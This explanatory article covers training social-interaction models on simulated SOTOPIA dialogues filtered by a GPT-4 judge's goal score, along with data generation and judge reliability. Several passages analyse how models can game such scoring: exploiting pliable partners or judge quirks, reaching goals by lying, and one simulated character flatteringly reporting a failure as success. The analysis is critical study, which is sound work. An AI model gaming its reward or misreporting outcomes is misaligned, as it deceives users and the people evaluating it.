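# Training Social-Interaction Models on Simulated Dialogues Filtered by Goal Score

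## What the method is and what it assumes

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Most language models serve as assistants, but training on simulated dialogues filtered by goal score prepares a model for conversations in which each side wants something and their goals may differ, such as haggling over a used car or asking a friend for a favour. Two models act out the conversation, a judge model scores how far each character achieved its goal, and the best-scoring conversations become training material. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment in *SOTOPIA-π*.

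In a simulated dialogue, two language models each receive a character's profile and goal and act as that character. For example, one model plays Sam, a 29-year-old software developer who wants to convince his friend Mia, a 50-year-old school principal, to come on a weekend trip. His instructions add that the trip will be more fun with more people, that they can share the expenses, and that he may offer some material benefit. The other model plays Mia, who has her own goal that Sam cannot see. Each model is called a role-play agent, and from Sam's side, the model playing Mia is the partner.

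Sam proposes the trip. Mia thanks him, says she has commitments that weekend that she can't get out of, and suggests another date. On the third turn, Sam says he understands but keeps trying to persuade her, arguing that sharing costs makes the trip cheaper for both of them and that a bigger group means games and better memories. The conversation continues until one of them leaves or the turns run out, and the whole exchange counts as one episode.

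The judge, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4, then reads the finished episode and gives each character a goal score from 0 to 10. If Mia gives way on the tenth turn, the judge might give Sam a 9. Wang and colleagues ran ten episodes of every social task, each with a different pair of characters, so Sam's score is compared with those from nine other attempts at the same task. A filtering rule keeps the best attempts and discards the rest. If Sam's episode is kept, a script cuts it into training examples, one for each of his turns. The input is everything Sam could see then (the scenario, his goal, the visible part of Mia's profile and the conversation so far), and the output is what he did next. For the third turn, the input ends with Mia's refusal and the output is "I totally understand!" followed by the sales pitch.

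The last step is finetuning, which means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. Finetuning adjusts the model's parameters so as to maximise

Σ log π(a | s), summed over all turns in the kept episodes.

The function π is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses an action in a given situation. Here the policy is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number, called a reward, for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Filtered finetuning is about the crudest version of this. It gives every turn in a kept episode a reward of one and every turn in a discarded episode a reward of zero. No turn gets a negative reward, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

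Wang and colleagues tried two sources of dialogue. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both Sam and Mia, and a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, learned to copy it. In self-reinforcement, the small model played both parts and learned from its own best episodes. The team also ran self-reinforcement after behaviour cloning. More recent methods use full reinforcement learning, but *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) and *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both keep supervised finetuning as a first step.

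### The SOTOPIA environment

Sam and Mia talk inside SOTOPIA, software that sets up social tasks, passes turns between the speakers and collects the scores. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a test. Wang and colleagues also used it for training, and had GPT-4 write new tasks so that the training tasks would not overlap with the test tasks.

A task combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each. In one of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios, a person is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. Both characters know the scenario, but neither knows the other's goal. How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Family, friends and romantic partners see each other's full profile except for secrets, acquaintances see a few facts such as name and occupation, and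 strangers see nothing.

The agents alternate turns. On each turn, an agent picks one of five action types: speak, communicate non-verbally (a smile, a hug), take a physical action (playing some music), do nothing, or leave. For the first three, it also writes what it says or does. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people could usually finish the tasks within it.

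At the end the judge rates each character on seven dimensions, giving its reasoning and then a whole number for each.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character reached its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in keeping with its profile |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
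| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse, including effects on reputation |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, in the short and long term |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

The secret and social rules scores have a maximum of zero because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and lawfulness as a baseline that earns a character no credit. Papers often also report an overall score, which is the average of all seven dimensions. Its maximum is 40/7, or about 5.7, so GPT-4's overall score of 3.31 in the original tests is better than it would be on a ten-point scale. *SOTOPIA-π* filters by goal completion alone because GPT-4's ratings agreed best with people's on that dimension.

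The test set has 90 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues drew five pairs of characters for each from a cast of 40, which makes 450 tasks. They also chose a hard subset, SOTOPIA-hard, made up of the 20 tasks with the widest gap between a high estimate of what any model could score (the average plus three standard deviations) and a low estimate of what GPT-4 would score (its average minus three standard deviations). On those tasks, people talking to people averaged a goal score of 6.15, while GPT-4 talking to people averaged 4.85.

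Later papers count the same hard subset in different units. Wang and colleagues use 14 hard scenarios. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) lists 70 hard tasks, because each scenario has five character pairs. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 140 configurations, because the tested model plays both roles in turn. The original 20 tasks probably fall within 14 scenarios, since several tasks can share a scenario.

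One caution about any SOTOPIA score is that the characters often cannot all get 10 out of 10. No price for the antique chair satisfies both a buyer who wants to pay $80 and a seller who wants $90. Jiang and colleagues consider such opposed goals typical of SOTOPIA and conclude that even perfect training could not raise scores indefinitely, because one character's gain is the other's loss. Zhou and colleagues, however, call most of their scenarios fundamentally cooperative. The weekend trip is somewhere in between, since Mia might be glad she went.

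Scores from different papers are also not comparable. Gong and colleagues still use SOTOPIA's goal score as their main measure in November 2026. Their base model, Qwen3.5-Flash, averages 6.62 across the 90 scenarios before they add anything to it, while GPT-4 averaged 7.62 in 2023. Both the partner and the judge changed between those two results, so the lower score does not show that the newer model is worse at this.

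### Why train on invented conversations

Yu and colleagues list customer service, tutoring and conflict resolution among the uses for a model with social skills. A model could learn these skills from many examples of people using them, but it is hard to recruit enough people. *ACE* (2024) used negotiations that students recorded during an MBA course. Fifty students produced 42 dialogues, of which 40 were usable. For *CaSiNo* (2021), a collection of campsite negotiations, researchers offered each participant $2 for a task of about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to $3, so each dialogue cost between $4 and $10.

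Larger collections exist, but each covers one kind of situation. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey, lists 6,682 dialogues about prices on Craigslist and 1,017 in which one person asks another to give to charity. Human dialogue can be cheap to collect if the task is small. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues at 15 cents each plus a small bonus, but participants only had to agree on how to divide a set of items. By contrast, one round of data collection in *SOTOPIA-π* produced 1,000 episodes (ten for each of 100 tasks) covering negotiation, collaboration and competition, without human participants.

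*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) notes that most negotiation datasets come from recruited participants playing assigned roles, and that these may not reflect how people negotiate in business or politics. The realistic alternative to two models playing Sam and Mia is therefore two paid strangers playing them. Human role-play is still a better source on how people talk, but it is closer to simulated dialogue than the phrase "human data" suggests.

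The dialogues are simulated because of cost, and a judge scores them because a computer has no direct way of telling whether a conversation went well. Reinforcement learning has done best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run a unit test, a short program that feeds input to a piece of code and checks the output. *RubricHub* (2026) explains that this approach is hard to apply without a clear ground truth. Some social tasks have one. In *Deal or No Deal?*, every item has a value for each participant, so a few lines of code can work out who did well. But nobody can write a unit test for whether Sam convinced Mia or merely wore her down, or for whether an apology mended a friendship.

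The method uses a judge model because it can score any conversation. But according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training with this kind of reward depends strongly on the quality of the verifier, which here is the judge model.

### The argument in four premises

The method is based on the claim that training a model on the kept episodes will make it better at reaching social goals with real people and no worse in other respects. This claim depends on four premises.

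1. Simulated dialogues resemble the interactions that the model will face. This is false if real people in Mia's position refuse, take offence or lose interest in ways that a model playing Mia does not.
2. The goal score tracks real success. This is false if the judge gives high scores to episodes in which a careful human reader would conclude that Sam did not get what he wanted.
3. High-scoring episodes contain behaviour worth copying. This is false if Sam got his 9 because this particular Mia was easy to persuade, or in spite of half the things he said.
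4. Copying that behaviour does not damage what the score leaves out. This is false if the model learns to reach goals by means that cost it nothing in the goal score, such as lying about what the trip will cost, or if it loses abilities that it had before.

Some of these assumptions can hold while others fail. A judge could be right every time about whether Mia agreed to come, and the kept episodes could still teach the model to nag. Some assumptions are also easier to meet than others. Picking the best of ten attempts at the same task only requires the judge to rank them roughly correctly, so a judge that added two points to every score would keep the same episodes. An error that depends on style is far more harmful. If the judge overrates warm, wordy speeches, the filter will favor them and the model will learn to make them.

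A rising score on SOTOPIA is weak evidence for the first two premises, because the test also uses simulated partners and, in *SOTOPIA-π*, the same judge that selected the training data. If the partners are unrealistically pliable or the judge scores certain phrases too highly, a model that has learned to exploit either will score well. GPT-4 wrote the training tasks, played the expert, selected the episodes and graded the result, so any quirk of GPT-4 could have affected all four stages without showing up in its own scores. Wang and colleagues did also have people rate a sample of 28 test episodes for each model.

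## Generating the dialogues

### Writing the social tasks

Wang and colleagues based the situations for dialogues like Sam and Mia's on three existing collections: Social Chemistry, which covers social and moral norms; Social IQa, which tests commonsense reasoning about social situations; and NormBank, which covers norms that depend on the setting. They randomly drew 170 short phrases from each, excluding any that the SOTOPIA benchmark had already used. They gave GPT-4 one phrase at a time, along with definitions of a scenario and a social goal and a few examples, and had it write one task per phrase. This produced 462 tasks from 510 phrases. The other attempts failed, probably because the phrases were too vague.

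GPT-4 turned the phrase "Travel without food" into a scenario in which two friends leave on a spontaneous road trip without packing any food. They assumed they would find somewhere to buy it on the way, but now they are in a remote area with nowhere to do so for several hours. One friend's goal is to keep going. This character is described in the instructions as excited by the adventure and able to suggest foraging or rationing any snacks they have. The other friend wants to get food, by turning back or finding the nearest town, and thinks it was irresponsible to set off without any. The goals come with suggested arguments, as with the hint that Sam could offer Mia some material benefit, so some of the apparent social skill in the resulting dialogues comes from the task description.

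Each round has 100 tasks, and each task is run ten times. For each task, a script randomly draws ten pairs of characters from the same 40 profiles that the SOTOPIA test uses.

People checked the original SOTOPIA tasks by hand, but nobody checked these, and at least one is faulty. In a task that GPT-4 wrote from the phrase "Being mad at my friend", Agent1 has wrongly accused Agent2 of sharing a secret and wants to make up. Agent2's goal is to "understand Agent2's feelings" and give them space to express any resentment. GPT-4 seems to have mixed up the two characters, which leaves it unclear what a model playing Agent2 should achieve and what the judge should score. This is one of only two sample tasks in the paper's appendix, so other tasks are probably faulty too. Wang and colleagues accept lower quality in exchange for quantity and suggest that better selection might improve the results.

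Later projects have reused these tasks along with their flaws. *SOTOPIA-Ω* and *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) both take their training tasks from 410 of the scenarios. *SDPO* trains a model on matched pairs of better and worse stretches of dialogue.

### How a turn becomes a training example

The input in the training example for Sam's reply to Mia's refusal is the same eight-part prompt that the model received when it played that turn.

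| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Two friends are talking about a weekend trip |
| Sam's profile | Age, job, cooking skills, personality, and his secret (he donates to charities) |
| Mia's profile | Age, job, two cats, personality; secret: "Unknown" |
| Sam's goal | Convince Mia to come, with reasons and a hint about material benefits |
| Mia's goal | "Unknown" |
| Conversation so far | Sam's invitation and Mia's refusal |
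| Available actions | The five action types, with a note on when leaving is acceptable |
| Format | Instructions to answer with an action type and its content |

The output is Sam's sales pitch in a fixed format, `{'action_type': 'speak', 'argument': '...'}`. Because the output includes the action type, the model also gets examples of when to smile, do nothing or walk away. The note on leaving allows a character to go if it has reached its goal, feels uncomfortable or has lost patience.

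An episode that runs to the 20-turn limit gives ten such examples for each character. Mia's turns can become training examples too, with her goal filled in and Sam's unknown. Neither the goal score nor the partner's goal appears in the input, so the model trains with the same information it will have in a test.

### Who plays the partner

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play both characters for behaviour cloning, and the model in training play both for self-reinforcement. They chose GPT-4 as the expert because pairs of GPT-4 agents had scored highest in earlier SOTOPIA tests. The partner was therefore as capable as the character whose turns became training data, and had the same behavioural tendencies. But they always tested the trained models with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, as the partner.

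A model's goal score depends heavily on its partner. In the results that *SOTOPIA-Ω* collects, GPT-4 averages 8.60 when it talks to itself and 7.62 when it talks to GPT-3.5. A stronger partner can also raise a weak model's score. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 averaged 6.38 with a copy of itself and 7.19 with GPT-4o.

Ma and colleagues generated their episodes by having the model talk to itself and to GPT-4o. They found that weak models tend to stubbornly repeat their demands, particularly against a copy of themselves. Imitating a stronger model made their 8-billion-parameter Llama model more communicative, but also easier to persuade. Its score rose in conversations with itself and fell slightly in conversations with GPT-4o. They also warn that when two attempts at a task start from scratch, one may score higher because the partner behaved differently. A model that copies its own side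 of such an episode learns little about what it should do.

### One writer or two agents

It is cheaper to give one model both characters' goals and secrets and have it write the whole dialogue. The results look better than conversations between two agents with hidden goals, but they are worse for teaching a model to deal with someone whose goals and secrets are hidden.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared three ways of generating dialogues in SOTOPIA: one all-knowing model writing both sides, two agents with hidden goals, and two agents who could see each other's goals and secrets. They ran 450 simulations of each with GPT-3.5 and another 450 of each with the open model Mixtral-8x7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. The single writer's dialogues had significantly higher goal scores than those between agents with hidden goals. Human raters also found them more natural,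 partly because the separate agents were long-winded.

Two kinds of task show why the single writer succeeds more often. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, and each has a private list of friends. Agents who could see each other's lists scored about as well as the single writer, so the ordinary agents did worse because they lacked that information. In the single writer's dialogues, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% for agents with hidden goals. For example, one character would ask about Jacob, who would turn out to be the mutual friend.

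The other task is haggling over an item on Craigslist. Here the single writer scored significantly higher even than agents that could see each other's goals. Its buyers and sellers made a deal in 94% of conversations, while agents with hidden goals made one in only 30% and otherwise tended to walk away. The study gives no rate for people, so 30% may be too low. But the single writer controls both sides and can make them agree at any point, which no negotiator can do.

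Zhou, Su and colleagues then finetuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 dialogues by the single writer and had it play against itself with hidden goals. It now made a deal 93% of the time, and its goal scores on the haggling task rose. The researchers attribute this to an agreeable style rather than to negotiating skill. The model barely improved on the mutual-friend task. In one example, the original agents solved the problem sensibly by having one of them read out five names from his list. The finetuned model instead asked about Chris, described Chris's hobbies and employer when the other character didn't recognise the name, and then tried Demetrius. It had learned to name one friend confidently, but it lacked the knowledge that made this work for the single writer.

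*SOTOPIA-π* avoids this problem by using two agents with hidden goals. But the haggling result is a warning for any method that trains on goal scores, because a model can raise its score by becoming more willing to agree.

### Adding negotiation strategies

Two agents with hidden goals get stuck. *SOTOPIA-Ω* scored GPT-4's conversations with itself turn by turn and found that goal scores hardly rose after the first few turns, as each character kept restating its position. A model that imitates such conversations learns to get stuck as well, so *SOTOPIA-Ω* intervenes while the dialogue is being written.

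Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, plays both characters. After six turns, it starts rating how far each character has come toward its goal and how far it is likely to get in the next few turns. It makes each rating five times and averages the results. The two averages determine how the model produces the next turn.

| Current score | Predicted score | How the next turn is produced |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 or lower | Below 8.5 | A four-step negotiation procedure |
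| 7.5 or lower | 8.5 or higher | A prompt to take the other side's perspective |
| Between 7.5 and 8.5 | Below 8.5 | A prompt to take the other side's perspective |
| Any other combination | | No intervention |

The researchers chose these thresholds by judgement, using GPT-4's past scores as a guide, because there were too many combinations to test.

The negotiation procedure comes from a textbook on the subject. First, each character lists what it cares about and writes down a utility function, a formula for how much an outcome is worth to it:

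U = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ uᵢ

Here the uᵢ are the n things that the character values, and the model chooses a weight wᵢ and a ratio rᵢ for each. Next, the character guesses the other side's function and looks for things that matter a lot to one of them and little to the other. Each side then makes an opening proposal. Finally, they take turns accepting the other's proposal, revising it or offering a new one. At each step, the model writes a draft and rewrites it as natural speech. If the finished dialogue scores below 8.0 (or 8.5 if the procedure was not needed), the model starts again, up to three times, and keeps the best attempt.

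In one example, Hendrick wants his friend Ethan to give $500 to a charity for children in Syria. Ethan has only $300 to spare and says so in his first reply. After six polite turns, the current score is 7.0 and the predicted score is 7.17, so the procedure starts. Hendrick offers Ethan public recognition, regular updates and a role as co-chair of an event, and asks for help with the charity's website. Ethan accepts, and the current score rises above 8.

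Ethan still gives $300, so Hendrick is no closer to his goal, which was about money, than he was after Ethan's first reply. One could call this a creative solution, since Ethan's software skills may be worth more to the charity than another $200, or a failure that the model described flatteringly. Hendrick encourages the kinder reading by announcing that "my overall benefits have surpassed my original goal", which is not how people talk to their friends.

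Models trained on these dialogues score higher on the hard tasks than models trained on dialogues without the strategies, but the size of the gain depends on the partner. Training with the strategies raised a Mistral-7B model's average score from 6.19 to 7.28 when it talked to a copy of itself, but only from 6.01 to 6.31 when it talked to GPT-3.5. The procedure seems to work best when both sides know it, and most people a model will talk to have not learned it. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to only one character during generation, the resulting model scored 5.94 with GPT-3.5 on the hard tasks, no better than the model trained without strategies.

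### Do simulated conversations resemble human ones?

*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models reproduce the awkward parts of human conversation. The researchers took 300 excerpts from debates and from business, academic and government meetings. For each excerpt, they gave a model a description of the participants, a summary of what had happened and the last 30 turns, and had it write the next 30. They then compared the model's turns with the real next 30 turns.

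Another model, o4-mini, counted the turns that showed any of ten behaviours. The first three columns of numbers below are averages per 30-turn continuation, which GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time. The last two come from a smaller test with a chatbot and count only the user's turns.

| Behaviour | People in meetings and debates | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 finetuned on human conversations | People talking to a chatbot | GPT-4.1 playing the person |
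|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Factual error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
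| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Evasive or partial answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

o4-mini found no misunderstandings, interruptions or evasive answers in 300 simulated continuations. Excluding repetition and redundancy, which GPT-4.1 produced too often, people showed these behaviours about 4.5 times per continuation and GPT-4.1 about 0.5 times. The higher rate of persistent disagreement in the simulated meetings and debates comes entirely from one set of formal debates, where speakers are expected to disagree.

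One excerpt is from a meeting about the design of a remote control. Thirty turns later, the real team was discussing whether infrared signals bounce off carpeted walls. In GPT-4.1's version, the team had by then chosen the chip, decided what the scroll wheel would do, set deadlines and ended the meeting.

Describing the problem in the prompt did not fix it. When GPT-4.1 was given the list of ten behaviours and asked to use them at the rate seen in the conversation so far, it produced far too many of them. On a ten-point scale of collaborativeness, where the human conversations averaged 5.7, its score dropped from 8.6 to 1.3. Finetuning GPT-4.1 on human conversations brought the score to the human average, but the table shows that the resemblance was superficial. The finetuned model repeated itself five times as often as people did, and in one example its characters did little but agree with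 each other. The goal score is also a single number for a whole conversation, so it could hide similar differences.

The counts are rough. When five doctoral students checked 1,080 turns, they found less than half as many evasive answers as o4-mini did and a quarter as many cases of unclear intent. Those are the two most common human behaviours in the table, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks. The students hardly agreed with each other on misunderstandings. Still, overcounting can't explain why o4-mini found none of these behaviours in GPT-4.1's conversations. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though GPT-5.1 was further from the human scores than GPT-4.1 when both used the ordinary prompt.

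Meetings also differ from Sam and Mia's dialogue. They had between four and 26 participants on average, depending on the source, and one model wrote all the parts. The chatbot test is closer, because it has two parties and the model plays only one of them. Kamoi and colleagues took 25 long conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4.1 replace the person. Real users persistently disagreed with the chatbot almost once per continuation, over four times as often as the simulated users. Twenty-five conversations is a small sample, and people may be blunter with a chatbot than with a friend, but the result matters because a partner who gives in too easily would inflate Sam's score.

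Other studies have found similar differences. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) counted words in group conversations and found that models used significantly fewer terms of disagreement and negation than people, and more words about reasoning, achievement and power. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compared simulated disputes with human ones. GPT-4.1 came closest to people on most measures, including how anger developed, but its strategic behaviour still differed notably from theirs. The people were also playing roles, so the study does not show how either the simulated or the human disputes would compare with real ones.

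It may be possible to create a difficult conversation partner with hand-written instructions. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of simulated crisis counselling, instructs the model playing the patient to be reluctant to open up, sceptical of unsolicited advice and emotionally disorganised. It still concludes that synthetic counselling dialogues miss the dynamics of human ones.

The premise that simulated dialogues resemble real interactions therefore looks weak for the moments that take social skill. The simulated Mia says plainly that she is busy and suggests another date. A real person might say "maybe", misread the invitation or change the subject, and Sam would have to work out what she meant. A model trained on the simulated dialogues has few such moments to learn from, and keeping only the highest-scoring episodes may remove some of them.

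## The goal score and the model that assigns it

The second premise, that the goal score tracks real success, depends on what the score measures and how reliably a model can assign it. Even if a simulated Mia behaved exactly like a real one, the model would still have to judge whether Sam got what he wanted.

### What the judge has to do

For goal completion, Zhou and colleagues instruct the judge to restate the character's goal, analyse how far the character achieved it, and then choose a score from 0 ("minimal goals achievement") to 10 ("complete goal achievement"). A higher score means the character "is making progress towards their social goals". To explain Sam's 9, the judge might write that Sam wanted Mia to join the trip and that she agreed once he offered to share the costs.

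The human raters who checked GPT-4's scores worked from the same instructions. They also saw both characters' complete goals and backgrounds, so they knew things the characters did not.

The wording leaves it unclear whether the score measures results or progress. Zhou and colleagues gave their human raters worked examples, which help a little. In one, a rater gives Naomi a 2 because she failed to get a friend to share a blanket. The guidance calls this a mistake, since an unmet goal should get a 0, but it also tells raters to give some credit if the character made an effort or came anywhere near the goal. In another, a rater gives Miles a 1 after he buys a BMW at his target price. This is also a mistake, because paying the target price meets the standard goal, and getting the lowest possible price is only a stretch goal.

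A score of 3 can therefore mean that a character got a little of what it wanted, or that it tried hard and got nothing. The instructions for GPT-4 include neither example and define only the two ends of the scale. Zhou and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 a description of each range of scores. Its agreement with people stayed the same on goal completion and got worse on several other dimensions.

### What the score leaves out

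An example that Wang and colleagues showed their raters illustrates how goal completion differs from the other dimensions. Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy. He gives some good reasons and offers to buy Noah a boba tea, and Noah agrees. Donovan scores 9 for goal completion, 3 for the relationship because the friends settled their disagreement respectfully, and −1 for material benefit because he has to pay for the tea. If he had nagged until Noah gave in, his goal score could still have been 9, but his relationship score would probably have been negative.

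A character's goal score also doesn't depend on how well the other side did. Sam can score highly even if Mia is unhappy with the outcome. Wang and colleagues tested models in conversations with GPT-3.5 and had people rate both sides. GPT-4 averaged 5.25 and its partner 3.64. Their small model, trained by behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement, averaged 4.29 and its partner 5.55, so its conversations had the higher combined score (9.84 against 8.89). Wang and colleagues take the partner's higher scores as a sign that the two sides were more likely to reach an agreement that suited both, though a model that gives in easily would produce the same pattern, and the sample is small.

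A goal score can also miss parts of social skill. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of model replies in 5,702 social situations and explained their preferences in writing. They often commented on whether a reply would bring a matter to a real conclusion, and also on whether it would calm a conflict or maintain a relationship. A goal score measures the first of these, but it measures the other two only if the character's goal includes them.

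### Three hard cases

Suppose Mia answers Sam's invitation with "I'd love to". He has completely achieved his goal, so by the definition he should get a 10. If she instead refuses twice and Sam patiently finds out what is bothering her, he still can't score more than 10, and he will score less if she only promises to think about it. The judge has no instruction to consider how hard the task was. The score is accurate in each case, but it is a poor measure of how much another model could learn from what Sam said.

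A character can get a high goal score for reaching a goal that is not worth reaching. In one SOTOPIA task, a character's goal is to injure a third person whom they dislike. A character who does this should get a high goal score, and the judge is supposed to record the violation under social rules. In a less clear-cut task, Sasha and Lily are prisoners facing execution. Sasha's goal is to persuade Lily to confess, which could reduce her sentence to life in prison, but Lily believes that she is innocent. If Lily confesses, Sasha gets a high score whether or not the confession was true or in Lily's interest. A character who reaches a goal by lying also gets a high score.

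The third case is a fair compromise. If the buyer and seller of the antique chair agree on $85, each misses their target by $5, and the instructions don't specify how many points to deduct for that. Some haggling tasks are a little more specific. The buyer of a phone has a target of $454, with a penalty for paying significantly more and a bonus for paying less, but the task doesn't give the size of either. Two judges could both follow the instructions and give a purchase at $480 different scores, such as a 5 and an 8.

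A character who compromises will usually get a lower goal score than one who gets everything they wanted. Zhou and colleagues noticed that when two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people tended to hold out for their own choice. They cite this as an example of people being more persistent, and people did get higher goal scores on the hard tasks. But between friends, taking turns may well be the better behaviour. Filtering for the highest goal scores will select for characters who hold out and win.

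### Why the filter uses only this dimension

Zhou and colleagues had people rate about 200 episodes and found that the average human ratings agreed best with GPT-4's on goal completion. The first two columns of numbers below are Pearson correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The last column uses kappa to show how well the human raters agreed with each other after the researchers grouped the scores into five categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

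| Dimension | GPT-4 and people, when models play | GPT-4 and people, when people play | People with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – | 0.95 |

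Goal completion is also the only dimension on which GPT-4's agreement with human raters was not weak to begin with and did not fall substantially when people played the characters. Agreement also depended on which model was the judge. Scores from Llama 2, an open model of the time, had a correlation of only 0.24 with human ratings of goal completion.

This is a sensible reason for choosing a training signal, since there is little point in filtering by a number that people would dispute. It justifies trusting GPT-4's goal ratings more than its other ratings, but it doesn't make the goal more important than the relationship or the truth. A correlation of 0.71 also leaves a lot of room for error, since a linear fit using GPT-4's scores accounts for only about half of the variance in people's scores (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

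A correlation also can't show whether a judge scores too high, because it is unaffected by an error that is the same for every score. Across all dimensions, when GPT-4's ratings differed from people's, they were more often higher than lower. But on the hard tasks that involved people, its goal scores were slightly lower. When GPT-4 talked with people, the judge gave it an average goal score of 4.85, while human raters gave it 5.25. The judge gave the people it talked with 5.95, and the raters gave them 6.53. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores therefore wouldn't produce human ones. All of these comparisons were also made before any training on the judge's selections, and such training weakens the judge's agreement with people.

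### How well people agree with each other

Checking a judge against people only works as well as people agree. Wang and colleagues had two people rate each test episode and report a pairwise agreement of 0.80 on goal completion and a kappa of 0.60. They used Randolph's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of pairs that agree and k is the number of categories. If raters chose at random among k categories, they would agree 1/k of the time, and κ would be 0.

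The paper does not give the number of categories, k, but the two figures fit k = 2, because (0.801 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.602. If so, the researchers divided the scale into high and low scores, and two raters put the same character in the same category 80% of the time. That is much weaker agreement than choosing the same number from 0 to 10 80% of the time.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, agreement on goal completion fell as the categories became finer, with a kappa of 0.50 for three categories, 0.40 for four and 0.38 for five. People can often agree that a character more or less succeeded or failed, but they agree much less on the degree. The high values for secrets and social rules in the table are less meaningful than they look, probably because nearly every character gets a 0 on those dimensions, which leaves raters little to disagree about.

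Both teams also screened their raters. Zhou and colleagues accepted 43 of 235 candidates. Wang and colleagues first planned to accept only people who scored within two points of the team, but so few passed that they also took candidates who explained their ratings well but scored some dimensions quite differently from the team. They discarded pairs of ratings that differed greatly, for example by more than five points on goal completion, and collected new ones. This affected about 20% of the data. If they calculated agreement after this step, as seems likely, 0.80 is higher than it would be for two ordinary readers. Raters disagreed most about poor conversations, such as those in which a character suddenly left before the two had agreed on anything.

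This limits what any test of a judge can show. If one person gives Sam a 6 and another gives him an 8, nobody can prove that the judge's 7 is wrong, or that a 9 would be. The correlation of 0.71 may also understate how well GPT-4 judges, since some of the mismatch comes from the human scores. More raters per episode would help with both problems, because individual quirks would partly cancel out.

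### Newer judges

Two tests from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether GPT-4's successors have closed the gap with people, and neither measures exactly what the filter depends on.

*Social Arena* tests judges with SocialArena-RewardBench, a set of 152 samples that each contain a social situation and two possible replies. In one *Social Arena* situation, two former colleagues meet at a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is being reorganised and he has been working weekends. Two models each write Alex's next reply, along with what Alex is thinking. The judge decides which reply is better, or that both are good or both are poor. Three human experts supply the correct label.

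A single human rater chose the same label as the experts 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max did so 43% to 45% of the time, where random guessing among the four labels would give 25%. The models' explanations for their choices matched the experts' in only 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 76% for people. With 152 samples, the differences between the four models are meaningless, but the gap of almost 40 percentage points in label agreement between them and people is far too large to be chance.

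The test shows that recent models still judged social behaviour very differently from people, which is a problem for any goal that depends on tact, such as mending a friendship. We can't conclude from it that a goal score is right less than half the time, because the judges compared single replies, not finished conversations, and Alex had no stated goal. Deciding whether a reply to a struggling friend is tactful is also harder than deciding whether Mia said yes. The four labels make the test stricter, since a judge that picks the slightly better of two good replies gets no credit if the experts called both good. All four judges are also older than the best models of late 2026.

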